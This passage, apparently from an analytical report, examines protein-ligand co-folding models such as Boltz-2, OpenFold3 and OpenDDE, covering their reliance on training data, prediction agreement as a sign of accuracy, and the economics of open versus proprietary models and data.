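Boltz-2 produces some shapes of a protein much too often, at the expense of others. Chignolin, a tiny protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 would produce it unfolded 0.0025% of the time. EF-Tu, a protein that bacteria need to build other proteins, has an open form when bound to the molecule GDP. Boltz-2 can produce that form accurately but almost never does.

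Some results are hard to explain by recall alone. When Hasyim ran Boltz-2 on EF-Tu with nothing bound to it, the model occasionally produced a half-open form that does not appear in its training data. Only one of two energy calculations indicated that this form would be stable. This is modest evidence that Boltz-2 has learned some of the physics of how the protein moves.

Three complexes from Runs N' Poses, which Hasyim labels by their PDB codes, show how varied the behaviour can be:

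| Complex | What Boltz-2 did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8A3A | Found the right pose, which closely resembles a training ligand | Could be physics or recall |
| 8CJG | Found the right pose 74% of the time, with very little resemblance to any training ligand | More than recall |
| 8C3U | Found only wrong poses, all at least 20 ångströms away and much more like the training ligands than the right one | Recall |

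Even for 8CJG, where Boltz-2 succeeded, 60% of the structures with the right pose contained the mirror-image form of part of the ligand. Boltz-2 has an optional correction for such errors, but Hasyim did not use it because it would have hidden what the model had learned.

These results cover only one model and a handful of proteins, but they suggest that Boltz-2 has learned some physics and also relies partly on similarity to its training examples. Runs N' Poses shows that current models succeed on unfamiliar ligands less than a third of the time.

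### When 25 predictions agree

A chemist therefore needs to know which predictions to trust. The similarity score from Runs N' Poses can't be used for this, because calculating it requires the measured pose. The models' own confidence scores are available without the measured pose, but they are unreliable.

Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tested confidence scores on seven models, including OpenFold3's second preview. Each model made 25 predictions for each ligand. The prediction with the highest confidence score had a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one chosen at random. In about three-quarters of cases, the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong, so better ranking would have made no difference.

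Checking whether the predictions agreed with one another did help. When all 25 were right, they differed by an average of 0.30 ångströms, compared with 3.11 ångströms when all 25 were wrong. The agreement among right predictions is partly inevitable, because predictions that are all close to the true pose must be close to each other. But wrong predictions could also have agreed, and mostly they didn't.

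Broster and colleagues turned this into a score. For each of the 25 poses, they find the three other poses closest to it and measure the ligand RMSD to each, counting anything above 2 ångströms as 2. If δ stands for these distances, then:

agreement = 1 − (average of all the δ values) / 2

If a pose's nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 ångströms away, their average distance is 0.4, so the pose contributes 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. A pose with no neighbour within 2 ångströms contributes 0. The set's score is the average over all 25 poses.

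The researchers then discarded physically impossible poses and checked the top-ranked remaining one. It was correct 96.1% of the time in the tenth of cases with the highest agreement and 5.8% of the time in the tenth with the lowest. Sorting the same cases by confidence gave 92.1% and 27.3%, so agreement is especially good at identifying predictions to throw away. Simply averaging the differences between all the poses works nearly as well as the formula.

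Agreement between predictions also indicates accuracy when similarity to the training data is misleading. In the 205 cases where the predictions agreed closely on a ligand unlike those in the training data, 82% of the top-ranked poses were correct, compared with only 31% in the 212 cases where the ligand was similar but the predictions were scattered. Every model got all 25 poses right for one ligand with a similarity of 4.6%, while four of six models got none right for another with a similarity of 90.2%.

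This is useful to drug companies because it works with any model and uses predictions they would generate anyway. It doesn't make a model more accurate, and a model can predict the same wrong pose 25 times. It may also depend on a fault in today's models. A real ligand can move between several positions in its pocket, so a model that reproduced this movement would give varied predictions even when it was right. Broster and colleagues accept that a good model might not produce nearly identical predictions.

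### IsoDDE and the open model that claims to match it

Isomorphic Labs claims that IsoDDE does better where the other models are weak. Besides the doubled accuracy on the hardest poses, the company reported better results on antibodies, and affinity predictions that beat physics-based software. If IsoDDE doubled AlphaFold 3's score on the 90 least familiar ligands in the table above, it would get nearly 60% of them right, about the same share as AlphaFold 3 gets right on FoldBench as a whole. That would be a major advance for drug discovery, but outsiders can't check the company's claims.

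In July 2026 OpenDDE's developers announced that their model had reached "IsoDDE-level co-folding accuracy". OpenDDE has the same general design as AlphaFold 3, but its pair table holds 384 numbers for each pair of tokens instead of 128. Its training data includes synthetic structures that OpenFold released, so that release has already helped another open model.

The evidence in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* concerns antibodies. The developers tested OpenDDE on three antibody sets, and it beat AlphaFold 3 and five open models on all of them. Jang and colleagues later ran OpenDDE on two of the same sets. The table shows how often each model's top-ranked structure was at least acceptable:

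| Antibody test set | OpenDDE, developers' test | OpenDDE, outside test | AlphaFold 3, outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench | 70.0% | 59.4% | 52.4% |
| 2026ARK-AB | 66.4% | 58.9% | 47.7% |

2026ARK-AB is the OpenDDE developers' own collection of 164 recent structures, on which OpenFold3 scored 21.9%. OpenDDE scored 8 to 11 points lower in the outside test than its developers had reported. The outside researchers limited each model to 25 predictions, prepared the inputs their own way and left out some structures, so the lower scores don't mean the developers' figures were wrong. OpenDDE, which any company can download, still led AlphaFold 3 by a clear margin.

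The developers' comparison on the three antibody sets doesn't include IsoDDE, so there is no shared test to show whether OpenDDE has caught up with it. They do plot both models on a chart of antibody accuracy against training scale, where they acknowledge that OpenDDE has narrowed the gap but not closed it.

For small-molecule drugs, the claim looks wrong. OpenDDE had the lowest scores of the four models that Jang and colleagues tested on ligands, both on FoldBench and on the least familiar part of Runs N' Poses. It got 14 of the 90 unfamiliar ligands right, against 26 for AlphaFold 3. If IsoDDE really is twice as good as AlphaFold 3 on such cases, OpenDDE is far behind it. OpenDDE doesn't predict affinity yet, so it can't be compared with IsoDDE on that.

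Different models are good at different things, so Jang and colleagues also tried combining them. Their method, SoupFold, converts the pair tables of four models into a common form, averages them and uses one model to build the structure from the average. The best combinations raised accuracy on FoldBench to 68.2% for antibodies and 67.7% for ligands, higher than any of the four models reached alone. On the least familiar ligands, the best combination predicted 28.9% correctly, the same as AlphaFold 3. Drug companies could not use these combinations as they stand, because AlphaFold 3 is one of the four models.

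## Who else pays for open models and open data?

A drug company that wants a free co-folding model doesn't need to support OpenFold or use its model. Boltz-2, Chai-1, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE are all open-source, and some do better than OpenFold3 on particular tasks. Their developers had different reasons for giving them away, which matter to drug companies because a co-folding model soon falls behind and the companies need somebody to keep releasing new ones. Two of the developers, Boltz and Chai Discovery, now keep their newest models closed.

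### Who pays, and on what terms?

The last column of the table is partly inference, since developers rarely spell out their commercial reasons.

| Model | Who paid | Licence | What outsiders get | Reason for the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Google | Non-commercial terms for weights, and at first for code, which Google DeepMind now lists under Apache 2.0 | Inference code, and weights on request | Protects Isomorphic's business |
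| OpenFold3 | Consortium members and public institutions | Apache 2.0, with CC BY 4.0 for data | Inference and training code, weights, training data | OpenFold's nonprofit host requires openness |
| Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 | MIT, with Recursion for Boltz-2 | MIT | Code and weights, plus training data for Boltz-1 | Academic research, which later brought Boltz customers |
| BoltzMol-1 and BoltzProt-1 | Boltz's investors | Proprietary | Paid access | Boltz sells their use |
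| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery's investors | Apache 2.0 | Inference code and weights | Made a new company known |
| Chai-2 | Chai Discovery's investors | Proprietary | No code or weights | Chai earns money from it |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | Apache 2.0 | Inference and training code, weights, training data | ByteDance earns its money elsewhere |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub, a charity | Open source | Code and weights | Biohub's charitable mission |
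| OpenDDE | Aureka AI Research | Apache 2.0 | Inference and training code, weights, benchmarks | Wider use, and improvements by outsiders |

Boltz began as a research project at MIT. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* announced the first Boltz model, with its code, weights and training data under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in closed commercial products. MIT developed Boltz-2 with Recursion, a drug company that relies heavily on AI, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT releases breakthrough protein-binding affinity model*. Recursion has also supported OpenFold through Valence Labs, an OpenFold member that it owns.

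Protenix comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Little of ByteDance's business depends on selling such models, so it loses few sales by giving Protenix away, but it could also end the project at little loss. Other technology companies have dropped such work. Meta, for example, built the first ESMFold, but a charity released the second.

That charity, Biohub, was founded by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. In May 2026 it released ESMFold2, together with a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures (Biohub, 2026). *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported that other scientists were especially impressed that ESMFold2 was fully open source. Biohub doesn't need customers, so it has less reason than a start-up to restrict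 access to its next model. But its work depends on its founders staying interested.

Chip makers also have a reason to pay, since every new model runs on processors. In October 2026, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA released their first jointly developed model for designing proteins (Stiffler, 2026, *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model*). The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given the institute a computing grant that its director, David Baker, called "transformational".

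OpenDDE is an example of how much these projects rely on one another. Aureka AI Research trained it on 400 graphics processors for most of the run, compared with 256 newer ones for OpenFold3, so it was not a cheap project. But *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* lists where the training examples came from. In the longest stage, 50% were PDB structures as prepared by the Protenix team. Another 35% were synthetic structures that OpenFold had released:

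28% long single proteins + 5% short single proteins + 2% disordered proteins = 35%

In that stage, 85% of the examples came from datasets that two other open projects had prepared. Aureka could have prepared its own, but at considerable cost.

A company that only needs predictions can therefore do without OpenFold today. It may not be able to in the long run, because the other free models might be worse, or arrive later, if nobody published the training data.

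### Do company models close once they earn money?

The case against relying on start-ups for open models is that they have a reason to stop releasing them. A start-up gives away its first model to attract users. Once it has them, investors want revenue, and the easiest way to get it is to keep the next model private and charge for it. The better the start-up's free model, the less it can charge for a closed one. In the earlier bargaining example, the supplier could charge up to $10 million for a closed model worth $30 million. If it then released a free model worth $28 million, it could charge only $2 million.

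Boltz says it can sell services around free models. In its founding statement, published by a16z, it argues that the work needs products and an organisation that can "build, maintain, and support them over time". Running a co-folding model on millions of molecules takes engineers and a lot of hardware, and a drug company may be happy to pay someone else to do it. Boltz is also a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must consider that purpose, but they don't have to release any particular model.

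By January 2026, Boltz had raised $28 million, launched a platform called Boltz Lab and signed a partnership with Pfizer. Boltz's chief executive, Gabriele Corso, said in TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost* that Pfizer's scientists had been among the earliest users of the open models.

That changed on 16 June, when Boltz launched BoltzMol-1, which searches for small molecules that bind to a target, and BoltzProt-1, which designs proteins. Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) calls them the company's first proprietary models. BoltzMol-1 is built around a version of Boltz-2 that Boltz has tuned for screening, according to LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API* (2026). The Boltz-2 that anyone can download is therefore no longer the company's best version for screening.

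The gap between free and paid models already appears large in protein design. Boltz reports that its paid model, BoltzProt-1, found working nanobodies (small antibody fragments) nearly three times as often as BoltzGen, the free model it replaced, which Boltz had released only seven months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in making the paid product look better.

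Part of the business does fit Boltz's reply. Customers can also pay to run Boltz-2 on Boltz's computers, although they could download it for free. Prices start at $0.025 per prediction, and Corso said it would cost customers at least that much to run the model themselves (Buntz, 2026, *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*). At that price, $460,000, the value of an equal share of OpenFold's donated computing, would buy about 18 million predictions. Renting may be the better deal for a company that wants predictions and doesn't want to alter the model.

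Renting also means accepting more of the supplier's choices. Buntz had an AI coding agent use Boltz's service to screen eight compounds against a well-known cancer target. The screen took about three and a half minutes and cost about 10 cents. However, Boltz's recommended filters discarded several of the most drug-like compounds before the model scored them. Users can change the filters, but only if they notice the problem.

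Large drug companies seem happy to pay. When Boltz announced another $110 million of investment in November, it said six of the world's 20 largest drug companies were partners. It also said paying customers' usage had grown 50-fold since June, though it didn't give the starting figure or its revenue. The company now has 40 AI researchers in London, according to Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026).

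Bristol Myers Squibb is a Boltz customer. In October it arranged to run Boltz's newer models in its own computing environment, Nexithon Technologies reports, so it doesn't have to send Boltz its proteins and molecules. It also belongs to OpenFold and helped train the AISB Network's private model. Having a free model it could alter evidently didn't stop it from paying for a closed one. Benchling, another OpenFold member, has invested in Boltz.

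Buying data may give Boltz another reason to keep models closed. Some of the models in BoltzMol-1 predict properties such as how well a compound dissolves. Boltz trained these on measurements from the data company Excelra, according to Business Standard's *Excelra's GOSTAR™ Powers Boltz's AI Models for Drug Discovery* (2026). A firm that sells data has good reason to object if a customer publishes a model trained on it, because the model could partly replace the data. The terms of this agreement aren't public, but such objections are likely to become more common as developers use up the public data and start buying more.

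Chai Discovery closed its models sooner. In June 2025 its chief executive, Joshua Meier, was offering to contribute the company's "open state-of-the-art structure prediction technology" to a British research project. A month later Chai described Chai-2, an antibody-design model that it has kept private. The company has had no trouble raising money since, and *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma* (Dotson, 2026) reported its latest round in July 2026.

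Both start-ups did what the sceptics predicted, at least with their newest models. Neither has withdrawn an older model, and they could hardly do so, because the licences let anyone with a copy keep using it and passing it on. A drug company that built its software around Boltz-2 can run it for as long as it likes, but it can't count on Boltz-3 being free.

Developers are still releasing open models, however. OpenFold's second preview, ESMFold2, OpenDDE and the British model OpenBind-0 all came out between March and August 2026. Of their developers, only OpenFold both allows drug companies to join and has a host that forbids it to close its models. That may be worth paying for as insurance, even when a rival's free model is better. It is worth less to a company that expects someone to release a good open model every year, as has happened since 2024.

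A closed model from Boltz is less bad for a drug company than one from Isomorphic. Boltz chose to sell infrastructure rather than develop drugs, as a16z's *Building AI Foundation Models for Molecular Design* explains, so it doesn't compete with its customers. Boltz says that customers own their inputs and outputs, and that it doesn't keep this data to retrain its models. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said in November that his company was not selling access to its models.

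### OpenBind and the shortage of public data

All these developers train their models on much the same public structures, and few of those contain a drug-like molecule, so someone has to measure more that do. The most advanced public attempt is OpenBind, based at Diamond Light Source, the British national facility that produces intense X-rays for research. OpenBind's senior investigators include Mohammed AlQuraishi and David Baker.

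The UK government announced OpenBind in June 2025 with up to £8 million in funding. The project aims to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins with ligands, along with affinity measurements, over five years (UK government, *UK to become world leader in drug discovery*). That would be 20 times all the public data of the previous half-century and about 25 times the 20,167 private structures that the five AISB companies contributed to their joint model.

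OpenBind uses automated chemistry to make large numbers of related compounds, then measures how each one sits in a protein and how tightly it binds. Having both measurements is valuable because most public structures come without a matching measurement of binding strength. A model trained on both could learn why two compounds that sit in a protein in nearly the same way bind with very different strengths.

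OpenBind released its first data in May 2026, on one protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The team measured the structures of 699 compounds bound to the protein and the affinities of 601 of them, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenBind unveils its first AI model for drug discovery*. BioBenchmarks' *OpenBind EV-A71 Structure-Affinity Dataset* (2026) lists the licence as CC BY 4.0, so drug companies can train on the data and keep the resulting model private. In August OpenBind released another 717 structures, of a plant enzyme and of dengue and Zika virus proteins.

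OpenBind is a long way from its target. In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026), the team reports 800 measurements in seven months:

800 ÷ 7 ≈ 114 a month

500,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 8,300 a month

To reach 500,000 structures in five years, it would have had to work about 70 times as fast from the start. The first months of an automated laboratory are bound to be slow, and the team says it will now increase production. But £8 million is only £16 per structure, which can't cover the work. The government always described its money as a start and planned to invite companies and charities to invest too.

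Even a tenth of the target would give the public more than twice as many structures as the AISB companies pooled, though they would be different structures. OpenBind has so far studied a few proteins in great depth, mostly from viruses, whereas drug companies' archives cover the human proteins they have worked on for decades. Training a model on many structures of one protein doesn't always make it accurate on others, or even on that protein. Colbert reports that when the OpenBind team fine-tuned models on small fragments bound to a protein, the gains varied. On the dengue and Zika proteins, which are flexible and unlike most of the training data, the models often failed to find the right pocket.

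Two other projects are meant to add data. Voss (2026) reports in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* that LIGAND-AI, a partnership announced in January 2026, plans to build open datasets that would help AI propose drug candidates by 2035. The Virtual Biology Initiative, which is far larger, expanded to $1.8 billion in October 2026, and its funders include Google DeepMind and Isomorphic.

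Isomorphic supports OpenBind too. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, welcomed the project at the launch because good biochemical data leads to better models, "which in turn helps us design new drug candidates faster". Isomorphic backs open data because it gains when data is cheap and plentiful, but it keeps its models closed because they are its advantage over competitors. Drug companies follow the same commercial logic when they back open models. They gain when models are cheap, and they have little reason to give away their own advantages, which are their molecules and data archives.

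The British government has funded both open data and a company with proprietary models. Its Sovereign AI programme, which funded OpenBind, also bought a stake in Isomorphic in May 2026, according to the government's announcement, *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*. The programme didn't disclose the amount, but it typically invests £1–10 million. The announcement praised Isomorphic's proprietary models. The government wants a strong British AI industry, and it can pursue that by supporting either open data or companies that keep their models proprietary.

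Open data therefore won't by itself help open models catch up with Isomorphic. Isomorphic can train on OpenBind's structures too, and it can add its own data and has billions of dollars to spend on computing. The new data could still narrow the gap if the shortage of data limits open models more than Isomorphic's. OpenBind also plans blind challenges, in which developers predict structures before the team publishes them. These would make it easier to see how large the gap is, if Isomorphic chose to enter.

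### Do private versions weaken the public one?

The AISB companies' private version of OpenFold3 places ligands correctly more often than any public model Apheris tested. One worry is that if the companies with the best data also have the best model, they may gradually lose interest in supporting the public version everybody else uses.

Private training hasn't taken any structures away from the public so far, because the companies weren't publishing them before, but it could in future. When a company abandons a drug project, the structures no longer reveal anything useful about its plans, so it may let its scientists publish them. If those structures can improve a private model, the company has a new reason to withhold them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening, but one could count the structures that drug companies deposit in the PDB each year.

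On the other hand, the companies need a public model to build a private version from. Retraining is cheap once the structures are ready. By the earlier estimate, the AISB run cost about $29,000 in computing per company. Whenever OpenFold releases a better model, the companies can fine-tune it on the same structures for a similar sum. If the improvement carries over to the private version, they have a good reason to want OpenFold to continue.

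How much the companies gain from a better public model depends on whether the improvement from private training carries over to it. In the AISB run, joint training raised OpenFold3's share of correct poses by about 18 points, to 47%. If OpenFold released a new model that got 37% right before any private training, about as good as the best public model in that test, another 18-point gain would bring it to 55%. But the new model may already have learned some of what the old one learned from the private structures. In the extreme case, joint training would bring it only to the same 47%, and the companies would gain nothing from the better public model. Apheris could find out by training two generations of OpenFold3 on the same private data and publishing both scores.

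The companies' behaviour suggests that they value the public model, though the evidence is thin. Novo Nordisk and Bayer, which plan to adapt OpenFold3 to their own data, both help to run OpenFold. Johnson & Johnson joined OpenFold in July 2025, four months after it began working on the AISB Network's private version. AbbVie began working on the private version at the same time as Johnson & Johnson, but isn't on OpenFold's published member lists. A company can want somebody to maintain the public model without paying for it, and private training doesn't solve this free-rider problem.

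Private training probably helps the public models as long as the companies depend on new releases from OpenFold. It could start to hurt them if the AISB companies kept improving their own weights and stopped adopting OpenFold's new ones, which they have the engineers and money to do. For now, they would be giving up free improvements, since OpenFold and its academic partners do most of the work on the model's design.

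Companies can also support public data without opening their archives. For example, Astex, which belongs to both OpenFold and the AISB Network, was excited to be involved in OpenBind, according to its chief scientific officer, David Rees. Measuring new structures of a virus protein reveals nothing about Astex's drug projects, so a company can approve this work much more easily than the publication of old files.

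### General-purpose AI models as suppliers

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins. If such models become good enough to replace specialised ones, having the weights of OpenFold3 will do less to protect drug companies from relying on an outside supplier, because companies can't download GPT-6 or train it on their own computers.

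Scientists are also starting to use general-purpose models to run the specialised ones. Boltz designed its service to work with coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Corso said Boltz's own chemists and protein engineers had been using its models this way for months. A company that works like this could replace Boltz with OpenFold3 fairly easily, but would still rely on an outside supplier for the agent.

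Some of these suppliers are moving into drug development, as Isomorphic did. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, and made Mithril's programmes its first in-house drug projects. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio the same month to extend its work on AI agents for drug development. A drug company that joined OpenFold to avoid relying on one possible competitor could end up relying on another.
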